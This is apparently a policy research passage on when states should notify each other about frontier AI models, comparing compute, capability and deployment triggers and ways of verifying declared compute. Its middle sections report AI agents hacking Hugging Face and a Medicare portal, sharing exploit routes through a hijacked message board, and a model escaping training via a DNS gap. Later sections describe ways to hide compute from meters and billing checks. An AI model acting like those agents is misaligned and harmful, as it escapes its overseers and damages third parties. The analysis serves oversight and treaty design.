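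The test would miss an average of 0.8 dangerous models a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of catching all four models is 0.8^4, or about 41%, so in most years at least one would go undetected. If the errors have a common cause, such as a skill that the test leaves out, the test could miss all four at once.

The results change if fewer models are dangerous, or if states use a second test and give notice when either one is positive:

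| Case, with 20 models | Correct notices | False notices | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four cross, one test | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| One crosses, one test | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Four cross, two independent tests | 3.8 | 3.0 | 0.2 |

When only one model crosses the threshold, about 70% of the notices are false, even though the test is no worse than before. Notices about a new and rare ability would therefore be mostly false at first. Adding a second test cuts the misses to a fifth but nearly doubles the false notices. In practice, a second test would help less, because two tests of the same skill tend to fail on the same models.

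These error rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. To measure how often a test misses a dangerous model, researchers would need to know which models are dangerous, and for the worst harms, they hope never to learn this from experience.

If the duty is only to notify, states should probably accept more false notices in order to miss fewer real cases. But a false notice about capability can do more damage than an unnecessary one about compute, which reveals only that a company ran a large computation. A notice that a model can break into well-defended systems might lead a rival to speed up its own work or try to steal the weights. States could reduce this danger by reporting only the type of capability and how confident they are, but recipients would then have less information for preparing their defences.

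### What two countries would have to share

For a result to mean the same in two countries, their governments would need to define the capability in the same way, including whom the model helps and what those people could have done without it. They would also need comparable tasks and the same rules for elicitation, scoring and the margin of error. If Chinese testers allowed a model thirty tries and American testers allowed one, their results would differ even if everything else matched. Anthropic recommends that countries harmonise their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom.

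The evaluation tasks would be difficult to share. A good test of whether a model can help with biological weapons may contain information that no government wants to circulate. A developer that knew the tasks could also train its model to do well or badly on them. States could keep their tasks secret and exchange only the results, but then no state would know how demanding another's test was.

An evaluation result is also hard to judge without background information. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, a draft of an internal review, and five passages missing from the public version of the company's report. A foreign government might get much less cooperation than METR did.

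States would not need a common test if they used the developer's own conclusion as the trigger. When a company concluded that a model had crossed one of its thresholds, or that it could not rule this out, its government would tell other states what the company had concluded and how it defined the threshold. This could start at once, but a company without thresholds would never have anything to report, and the others could change theirs at will. Anthropic, for example, put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

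Alternatively, two governments could keep their own tests and compare them on a model that both can run. An American and a Chinese institute could each test the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro on their own secret tasks and exchange the scores. If the model scored 80% on one institute's tasks and 50% on the other's, each institute would have a rough idea of how to read the other's later results. The comparison would become less reliable as new models improved, so the institutes would have to repeat it whenever a much stronger open-weight model came out.

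## Deployment as the trigger: release, market entry and internal use

Under a deployment trigger, a state would notify others when a developer in its territory released a frontier model or began to use it. Governments would seldom disagree about whether a company had put a model on sale, whereas they could argue for months about whether it had passed a test. Several laws already attach duties to release. But a trigger limited to release would miss internal use, and in three well-known incidents of 2026, AI agents got out of control while OpenAI was running them internally.

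### From internal use to published weights

A developer can deploy a model in at least five ways. It can let its own staff use the model, for example to write code. It can give access to a few chosen partners, or sell access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model. It can offer the model to the public through an app. It can also publish the weights, which it cannot take back.

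Developers often take these steps weeks apart and skip some of them. The Information reports that in April 2026 Anthropic shared its model Mythos with selected partners instead of opening it to the public. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar preview in June. It also restricted GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations at first, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026).

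EU law uses "placing on the market" to mean the first supply of a model in the EU. A developer might launch a model in the United States months before Europe, so governments that each looked only at their own market would record different release dates for the same model. States could avoid this by using the date of the first release anywhere.

The date of a public release is the easiest of these to establish. The developer announces the release, and anyone with an account can confirm it the same day without estimating compute or testing the model's capabilities. A preview is harder to spot because the partners may have agreed to keep it confidential. Internal use may leave no public trace.

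### Laws that use compute for coverage and release for timing

The main American laws on frontier models use compute to decide which developers they cover, but many of their requirements apply when a model is released. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. None of the three requires anyone to inform another country.

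SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as President Biden's 2023 order. The developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model it intends to take past that threshold. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

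| Event | Duty under SB 53 | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Training begins on a model meant to pass 10^26 FLOP | A large developer must publish a general safety framework, but nobody has to report the run | The public |
| Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | Publish a transparency report before or at the same time | The public |
| Internal use by a large developer | Summarise any assessments of catastrophic risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
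| Critical safety incident | Report it within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Disclose it within 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |

Under the statute, a developer deploys a model when it lets an outside party use, change or copy the model, or build it into other software. Giving access to one paying partner is therefore enough. The definition excludes access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" and does not cover use by the developer's own staff.

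SB 53 deals with internal use separately. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer reviews risks before deciding to "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally", but the law does not define "extensively". Legislators considered making developers publish their assessments of internal use but chose confidential summaries instead, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

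New York's amended law also sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and requires a transparency report before or at deployment. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the law applies to developers who make their models available in New York. The law might therefore not cover a developer that kept a model entirely in-house.

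According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois largely follows the other two states and requires a report "before or concurrently with" deployment. A version of the bill published by the Illinois General Assembly uses California's wording on the decision to deploy a model or use it extensively. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit of large developers, starting no earlier than 2028. An auditor could check whether a company had assessed its internal models, though perhaps long after the company began using them.

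China's filing rules cover services offered to the public and have no compute threshold. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing from providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese company could therefore use a frontier model internally, or sell it only abroad, without filing under them. The rules also mainly cover the content that reaches the public, so a filing might contain little about hacking or weapons.

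### Hugging Face, Medicare and the September escape

In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI (2026) had said in July that it never intended to release this model, so a trigger based on release would not have applied to it.

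Agents running on the research model had turned an internal software store into a message board and used it to share ways of reaching the internet. On 11 July they used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. Mission Local reports that around 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. Sol agents played a smaller part, reproducing one of the exploits and copying some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI had begun offering Sol to selected partners in June, so a trigger based on partner access would have produced a notice about the model less involved in the incident.

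Hugging Face shut the agents out after two days. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its models on 20 July and announced the link the next day.

Accounts differ on when the EU found out about the incident. European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI had told them before it became public, Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Both could be right if OpenAI told the Commission shortly before publishing and the Commission did not tell Parliament.

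California's emergency office concluded that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The three state laws define a critical safety incident the same way, and three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires a model to have deceived its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether the Hugging Face attack met each of these conditions.

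The EU's rules may have a similar gap. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, points out that the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model enters the market, and that its incident-reporting duty applies only to models already on the market. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, replies that Sol had been released in Europe and that OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents involving it. That argument would not cover an incident involving only unreleased models.

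The Medicare breach is closer to a case for international notification, because an American company's agent broke into a foreign government's system. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent hacked into an Australian portal for health statistics and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) takes this date from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had earlier given the date as 18 July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

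OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of evaluation and training runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The message went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email. An earlier email to the same address could also have gone unread for hours, so a treaty could require each state to name an office that is staffed at all times.

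In September, an internal OpenAI research model escaped during training. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and used it on the 20th to reach a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the pause that followed also covered use of the most capable models with tools.

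The alarm sounded within 15 minutes and reached OpenAI's reviewers three minutes later, according to the Chinese newspaper report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026). OpenAI announced the escape on 25 September, and the report mentions no earlier notice to any government. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services kept running, so a government monitoring only released products would not have noticed the escape.

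Anthropic has had this problem too. It disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during tests. Two of the companies had not noticed until Anthropic told them, according to 北京商报.

Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) responded in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* by asking the companies to agree on a framework, open to outside checks, for controlling the pace of development. They wrote the three state laws, but their statement does not propose earlier reporting. OpenAI, meanwhile, has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

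### The case for a trigger at internal deployment

Arnold and Llerena argue that transparency laws should focus less on release and more on models the public cannot use. Developers are likely to be the first and most skilled users of their own models. The models they use internally will often be more capable than the ones they sell, and may have fewer safeguards. If companies also use these models to speed up their own research, the gap in capability could grow. A government that was notified only of releases would then know less and less about what the leading companies' models could do.

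An internal-use trigger would also apply to a model that a company never intends to sell. Under a release trigger, a developer could keep its best model for its own research indefinitely without giving notice, and a government could keep one for its intelligence services.

The 2026 incidents support this argument, but they also show that "first internal use" may be too late. The Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation and the September escape during training. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing evaluation and training runs. A trigger that applied only once staff had begun using a model for their work could miss all three. A better trigger might be the first time a model can act through tools, such as by running code or sending requests over a network, whatever the developer calls the activity.

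The Australian government could have learned from such a notice that a new kind of agent was running and whom to call about strange traffic. It would not have learned that its Medicare portal was at risk, because OpenAI did not know that either. States would still need a separate duty to report incidents. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI admitted neither it nor the industry has a standard for reporting misaligned behaviour found during training, evaluation and deployment.

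Even where a company has a duty to notify, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it did so on time. OpenAI has filed an incident report with the European Commission about a disused German wiki that its agents took over in the spring to exchange messages. The Commission would not say when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

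### Objections to an internal trigger

Internal use has no obvious first day. An engineer may try an unfinished model for an hour, then a team may use it for a week, and the model may have changed several times by the time the whole company has access. The word "extensively" in the state laws makes it easy for each developer to choose a late date.

A rule based on tools would be easier to apply. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has required monitoring of models' written reasoning in all tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. To meet this requirement, OpenAI has to know when it first applies to a model, so the company could record and report that date. Other developers might find this harder if they do not already keep such records, and a treaty would still need a way to exclude small models.

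Commercial secrecy is a more serious objection. If OpenAI had to give notice that it had begun running a new model, rivals would learn roughly how far the company had got, perhaps months before launch. Between the United States and China, the notice would also be a kind of military information. States could limit it to the developer's name, the date and the general type of model, leaving out test results and methods, but some companies would object even to that.

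Confidentiality rules can also stop a notice from reaching anyone who could use it. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to the federal government, but it does not allow the same for summaries about internal use, which only officials with a specific need may see. If the federal government had promised to notify other countries of internal deployment, it could not rely on California for the information.

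Arnold and Llerena criticise restrictions of this kind. They also point to Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act, which permits but does not require the Commission and member states to share information with non-EU countries that sign confidentiality agreements.

Developers also update internal models constantly. In May and June, OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several research models, each with many intermediate versions. A separate notice for every version would make the important notices hard to spot. Arnold and Llerena prefer periodic reports, which METR has also recommended because they give companies less reason to rush an assessment before a launch.

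But a developer can train, use and withdraw a model between two quarterly reports. OpenAI trained the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack in the spring and early summer and withdrew it in July, so a quarterly report could have arrived after the attack. States could ask for a short notice when a developer first gives a clearly stronger model access to tools, and leave smaller changes to the quarterly report.

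SB 53 requires those reports to summarize "any assessment" of internal risk. Arnold and Llerena warn that tying a duty to assessments without setting a minimum standard for them rewards a company for doing fewer or weaker ones. If internal use itself triggered the notice, a company would have to give it whether or not it had assessed the risk.

### Staged releases and renamed versions

If only public release triggered notification, a developer could postpone the notice by extending its preview. Governments might want the delay too. OpenAI said it limited the June launch of GPT-5.6 Sol at the US government's request and did not want this to become the "long-term default" (Fortune, 2026). According to The Information, OpenAI's chief executive told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer.

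The White House already knew about the model's capabilities, Axios reports in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). An executive order that month also planned a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government 30 days in advance, according to the University of Georgia's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. During the preview, the US government therefore had information that a treaty triggered by public release would not yet have required it to share.

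California's definition of deployment would mostly solve this, because a preview lets third parties use the model. But a developer could exploit the exception for evaluation by calling its first hundred customers testers and arguing that evaluation was their primary purpose. A treaty could restrict the exception to named organisations that report their findings and do not use the model in their own business.

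A developer could also present a new model as a small update to one that other countries already know about, or keep the same product name while replacing the model behind it. The three state laws address this by requiring a new report for a "substantially modified" version. But SB 53 leaves each large developer to explain in its own framework when a change is substantial, and competing countries would probably want a common rule.

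One option is to measure how much training compute the developer has added. Suppose an increase of 20% required a new notice and a developer released a series of updates that each added 5%. If states compared each update with the one before, the developer would never have to give notice, even though the tenth update would have used 63% more compute than the original. If states compared each update with the last version notified, the fourth would require a notice, because 1.05^4 is about 1.22.

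Measuring compute would still miss some important changes to a model. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI tested how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of hacking evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. Removing those protections takes no training, so a rule on substantial modification would also have to cover cases where a developer weakens a model's safeguards or gives it powerful new tools.

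## When each trigger fires in the life of one model

The 100,000-chip training run in the earlier example does 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second for 90 days, a total of about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Compute, capability and deployment triggers could all apply to the resulting model. Depending on which is used, the first notice could come six months before pre-training starts (day 0) or more than five months after.

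### What the developer knows at each stage

Erben and colleagues divide a model's development into six "knowledge points". With each one, the developer becomes more certain how much compute it will use. The timings are approximate because companies keep their processes largely secret. The last column gives a plausible day for each point in the example.

| Stage | Usual timing | What the developer knows | Drawback of giving notice then | Example |
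|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Design ideas, approximate parameter count, most compute available | Very high uncertainty | Day −180 |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Architecture, rough parameter count, amount of data, preliminary plan | Compute estimate still quite uncertain | Day −60 |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tested architecture and training settings | Methods may still change | Day −28 |
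| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and the chips set aside for it | Little time for regulators to prepare | Day −10 |
| Training start | Day 0 | First measurements of actual compute use | Too late to prevent much of the spending | Day 0 |
| Training completion | Usually 2–6 months after the start | Final compute total | Too late for preventive action | Day 90 |

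At the planning stage, a company may know that it will have 100,000 chips for 90 days but not how it will use them. If it split the time into nine equal runs, each would use about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, below a threshold of 10^26. Scaling experiments, small training runs that help predict how a large one will go, remove much of this uncertainty.

Erben and colleagues prefer notice at the commitment stage, when the developer has a reliable estimate but has not yet spent most of the compute. They give inconsistent estimates of how much warning this would provide. In the main text, they place commitment between a few days and two weeks before training, but in the summary they give one to three weeks in one place and three to four weeks in another. Four weeks before training, a developer might still be running scaling experiments.

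A treaty could avoid this ambiguity by requiring notice a fixed number of days before training. But a developer that was ready early would have to wait. At the $2 an hour that Clark assumed for renting a chip, 100,000 chips cost $4.8 million a day, so two idle weeks would cost about $67 million. The company would probably find other work for the chips while it waited.

Recipients may not need the extra days before training if they only want to prepare for the finished model. Erben and colleagues give the example of a regulator that needs four weeks to set up an evaluation, and so needs at least that much notice before the model is complete. For this model, the deadline would be day 62. Earlier notice matters more if other governments want to ask questions before the run begins.

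### "Has exceeded" or "is expected to exceed"

The chips in the example do about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day. The run passes 10^25 FLOP on day 3 and 10^26 on day 29. If a treaty required notice once a run "has exceeded" the threshold, raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would delay the notice by 26 days. A threshold of 3 × 10^26 would delay it until day 87, three days before pre-training ended.

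If the treaty instead covered any run that a developer "expects to exceed" the threshold, all three thresholds would require notice at about day −10. The speed of the hardware would also matter less. The developer would pass 10^25 FLOP in seven hours with ten times as many chips, and in 29 days with a tenth as many.

The disadvantage is that other governments cannot easily find out what a developer expected. Suppose a developer plans a 26-day run, which would use 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and later extends it to 40 days. Under a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the duty to notify begins when the developer decides on the extension. A developer that decided on day 15 could claim that it decided on day 25.

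One remedy would be to apply the threshold to the longest run the developer is considering. A developer considering a run of up to 40 days would then have to give notice before day 0, even if it hoped to finish in 26. Erben and colleagues already want notices to include the shortest and longest planned durations.

### The two-week limit in EU law

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, as consolidated to 27 July 2026, a developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the requirement "is met or it becomes known that it will be met". The article does not specify when a developer ought to know that the requirement will be met.

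The European Commission's guidelines fill this gap by having developers estimate the total compute before starting the large pre-training run, since they must plan it and reserve chips by then. If the estimate reaches the threshold, the two-week limit applies. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures (3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in the example) and explain how the developer calculated it.

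Under this guidance the developer should know before day 0, but the Commission might not. If the developer finished its estimate on day −10, the two weeks would end on day 4, after the run had passed the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If it finished on day −1, it would have until day 13, when the run would have used about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The words "without delay" should bring the notice forward, but companies and regulators could disagree about how much sooner it is due. A treaty meant to give warning before training should set a deadline before training starts, as the 1988 missile agreement did for launches.

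The EU duty also depends on the developer's commercial plans. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as covering systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market". A company that planned to sell a model only in Asia, then decided on day 100 to offer it in Europe, might not have to notify the Commission until then. A treaty without this condition would avoid the delay.

### When tests and releases happen

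Suppose that after pre-training ends on day 90, the developer spends 30 days on post-training, which includes training the model to use tools, and lets its staff use the model from day 120. Two models from 2026 suggest how long the remaining steps might take.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that early signs during training suggested the model would be very capable. The company therefore spent 24 hours reviewing its behaviour before allowing widespread internal use, which began on 24 February. Anthropic gave selected partners access on 7 April, 42 days later. It decided not to make the model generally available, so a trigger based on general release would not have applied.

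OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). It had announced on 7 August that the model might have crossed a capability threshold, and it confirmed the crossing on 1 September. A capability trigger would have fired 27 days before release if it required only a possible crossing, and two days before release if it required a confirmed one.

OpenAI limited even that release at first. Inside the company, Astra had already gone through a restricted period before more staff could use it as a coding agent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this sequence in its account of internal deployment but does not date the steps.

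A test result may also lack a clear date. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Mythos Preview, saved at different points in training. The slower biological tests, including trials with human participants, used an earlier snapshot than the one Anthropic released. Late in the process, the company also found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model. A treaty would have to specify whether results from unfinished versions count. If they did, governments could get an earlier warning but might later have to correct it.

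### Lead time against certainty

With Anthropic's 42-day interval, the example model would reach its first outside customers on day 162. With OpenAI's intervals, the developer would find on day 135 that it could not rule out a dangerous ability, and would confirm the ability on day 160. Because the example combines two companies' timelines, it should be read as an illustration rather than a forecast.

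But a model can cause harm outside its developer well before it has customers, as OpenAI's models did during testing. The table therefore also shows the days until the example model starts practising with tools, which is assumed to happen on day 90.

| What triggers the notice | Day | Lead time before tool use | Lead time before outside customers | What is certain by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | −180 | 270 days | 342 days | Very little, and the run may never happen |
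| Expected to exceed 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP | −10 | 100 days | 172 days | The planned size, within a margin of error |
| Training starts | 0 | 90 days | 162 days | The run is under way |
| Has exceeded 10^25 FLOP | 3 | 87 days | 159 days | The run has passed the EU threshold |
| Has exceeded 10^26 FLOP | 29 | 61 days | 133 days | The run has passed the higher threshold |
| First use of tools | 90 | None | 72 days | Pre-training compute, and some early test results |
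| First internal use by staff | 120 | None | 42 days | The model is useful enough for staff |
| Dangerous ability not ruled out | 135 | None | 27 days | Testers have found serious grounds for concern |
| Dangerous ability confirmed | 160 | None | 2 days | The developer believes the model has crossed the threshold |
| First outside customers | 162 | None | None | Outsiders have access |

Waiting from day −180 to day −10 gives up a lot of lead time, but it replaces a guess with a good estimate. Waiting another 39 days, until the run has passed 10^26 FLOP, adds much less. Governments would confirm that the developer carried out its plan but would still know little about the model's abilities.

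The capability triggers provide the most useful information about danger, but in this example they fire only after the model has started using tools. A developer could make them fire earlier by testing snapshots during pre-training, though an unfinished model may not show all its abilities. The 25 days between "not ruled out" and "confirmed" would help recipients far more than the extra certainty, because two days is too short to repair much software.

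### What a notice before training could contain

At the 2024 Seoul summit, 16 companies voluntarily committed to assess their models' risks, including before and during training where appropriate, and to be open about how they do so. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what companies could tell the public or their own governments before a training run begins. Notices between states could draw on the same list.

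| Information | How a government could use it | Why a company might withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected start and end dates | Schedule evaluations and prepare cyber defences | Competitors could guess the launch date |
| Expected compute | See which thresholds the run will cross | It suggests costs and performance |
| Description of the training data, including any biological sequences | Look for particular dangers | The data may be valuable or raise copyright disputes |
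| Expected capability, and whether it approaches a risk threshold | Prepare for new risks | It reveals likely performance |
| Plans for monitoring the model during training | Judge whether the company would notice a surprise | Details could expose weaknesses |
| Location, owner, energy source and total power of the computing cluster | Know where large runs take place and assess threats to them | It suggests costs and might help attackers |
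| Physical, staff and computer security | Judge the risk of theft or sabotage | Details could expose weaknesses |
| Evaluators, with their resources and time | Judge how thorough the tests will be | Little reason, since companies often publish this later |

Belfield argues that reporting all this would add little work, because companies already have the information. A government could also check whether the answers are consistent. For example, it could question a developer that declared a huge run on very little data, or one that expected no improvement from ten times more compute.

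Rival states would have stronger reasons to withhold information. A government might tell an ally where a cluster was and how its owner protected it, but it would be unlikely to tell a country it suspected of trying to steal the model. Belfield points out that outsiders can often identify the largest clusters anyway, for instance from satellite images of their power plants. Security arrangements are much easier to hide. A first agreement between rivals would therefore probably cover only the dates, the compute, a broad description of the data and someone to contact.

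None of this would establish how dangerous the model will be. Belfield concedes that nobody can predict abilities perfectly from compute and data, and that surprises happen during training. Anthropic found, for example, that Mythos Preview's overall gains were above the previous trend, so a forecast based on that trend would have been too low. The company had to test the model to learn that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems without human help.

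Forecasts could still be useful if developers made them specific enough to check. The European Commission already asks developers that dispute a systemic-risk classification to provide actual or predicted test scores. Erben and colleagues mention a proposal for developers to predict a model's results on later tests, which would show regulators how well the developers understand their own methods. If a developer's forecasts had repeatedly been too low, other governments could be suspicious of its next one.

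Plans also change after a notice goes out. In August, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. A notice of a training run might need a window of several weeks, instead of the missile agreement's four days, and might have to be updated if the compute or the end date changed substantially.

### Training without a starting date

The day-by-day comparison assumes one large run with a clear beginning. Erben and colleagues warn that developers may move to continuous training, in which they keep updating a model and the compute accumulates without an obvious start or end. They also expect large-scale post-training to shorten the warning, because a developer that builds on an existing model can skip the design stage and may need fewer scaling experiments.

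OpenAI's work in 2026 already looks somewhat like this. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement-learning runs stayed on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI restarted a large run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, six days before it released the first version. When "Astra's training" started or ended therefore depends on which version and which run is meant.

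The Commission's guidelines treat later work as part of the same model, so a developer cannot restart the compute count with each version. But once the developer has notified the Commission, further compute does not appear to require another notice, even if years of post-training make the model far more capable.

For continuous training, Erben and colleagues suggest that the duty should begin when a developer commits to a training programme that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period. The length of that period could determine whether a company has to give notice. A company training continuously at a tenth of the example's speed would use about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days and 1.3 × 10^26 in a year. With a threshold of 10^26, it would have to give notice under a one-year period but not under a 90-day one.

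States could also require a new notice each time a model's total compute doubled. If the example run continued at the same speed after its first notice at 10^26 FLOP on day 29, further notices would follow on about days 58, 116 and 232. The interval would double each time, which would keep the paperwork manageable, but a short round of post-training might make the model more capable without triggering a notice.

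The trigger could also be a decision that the developer has to record anyway. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. A treaty could require notice whenever a developer approved such a document. This would give continuous training a series of definite dates for notification, but only if states first agreed how long a developer could keep training before needing a new approval.

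## Can another state tell that the trigger was crossed?

A state will not rely on a duty to notify if others can ignore it unnoticed. It may want to check the figure another government declares for a training run, and it also has to find out whether any runs went undeclared. Finding undeclared runs is much harder, because without a declaration nobody knows where to start looking.

Even domestic regulators have made little progress on checking developers' compute figures. Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on what developers reported and had no independent technical way to verify it.

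### Checking a declared figure

The easiest check is to compare an estimate of training compute based on the model's parameter count with one based on the hardware used. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a false report, and they suggest adding a third estimate based on the energy used in training. The European Commission can already demand the documents needed for these estimates, but a foreign government would have them only if a treaty required them to be shared.

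The check is also weak. If a developer's hardware-based count came to 5 × 10^25 FLOP and its parameter-based count to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, only the first would exceed the EU threshold, but the 5.6-fold gap would not be suspicious under the tenfold rule. A developer that invented a consistent set of figures would also pass.

Cloud companies' billing records provide evidence from someone other than the developer. They already show which chips a customer used, how many, for how long and how they were connected. Multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed and the time used gives an upper limit on the customer's training compute. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training from such data with 95% accuracy, but only among customers who were not trying to hide it.

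A developer can evade this check by using its own chips or by splitting a run among several cloud companies. Ansari cites an analysis showing that BLOOM's training, at 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could in theory have passed as 58 separate runs of 10^22 FLOP. Erben and colleagues add that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so even the European Commission would need foreign help. When a state is checking on a rival, the cloud company may also answer to the rival's government. Ansari rates these records a strong fit for domestic rules but of limited use for a treaty.

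A power meter avoids some of this dependence, because the operator's software cannot alter its readings. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated how much computation an operator could hide even from a perfect meter. The energy needed for an operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Inspectors have to allow for declared work that uses a lot of energy. A cheat can do that work as efficiently as possible and spend the difference on something else:

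hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × spread in energy per operation + spare overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The spread is the gap between the most and the least energy that a declared operation could take. Hidden work must fit within that spread and within the time the declared work leaves free. On Nvidia A100 chips, the worst-case limit on hidden work was 116% of what the machine could have done in the declared number format. The limit can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. A schedule designed to evade the meter hid at least 41% of the machine's capacity. With much more access, including the right to rerun the declared work, inspectors could lower the limit to 5.9%.

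The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example could do at most 7.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If its chips behaved like A100s, 0.41 of that would be 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, as much as the whole example run. Even the tightest limit would allow 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU threshold.

Meters are better at showing whether chips are training a model at all. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tracked this rhythm in simulated data centres. They detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

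The best disguise was to vary the amount of work in each step, which hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to train the model equally well. But other machines with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms, and nobody has yet tried the method on a real data centre.

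Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method on real hardware, though only on one chip and with a small model. The method records the chip's electric current during permitted work, such as running a finished model, and flags anything that looks different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods containing training, including training disguised in five ways. But the method can fail if training gets into the recording of permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 periods of training to the 340 used to set the alarm level, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore need to control what the chip was doing while they recorded it, as well as attach a probe inside the server, and few rivals would accept that for the sake of a notification agreement.

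### Finding a run that nobody declared

All these checks require someone to know where the chips are. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a design for recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster, explicitly excludes undeclared computing.

Governments can start with chip sales. Researchers usually convert different chips into H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a worldwide total based on financial reports and analysts' estimates. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that Epoch AI has since traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which is still ten times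 as many as in the example cluster.

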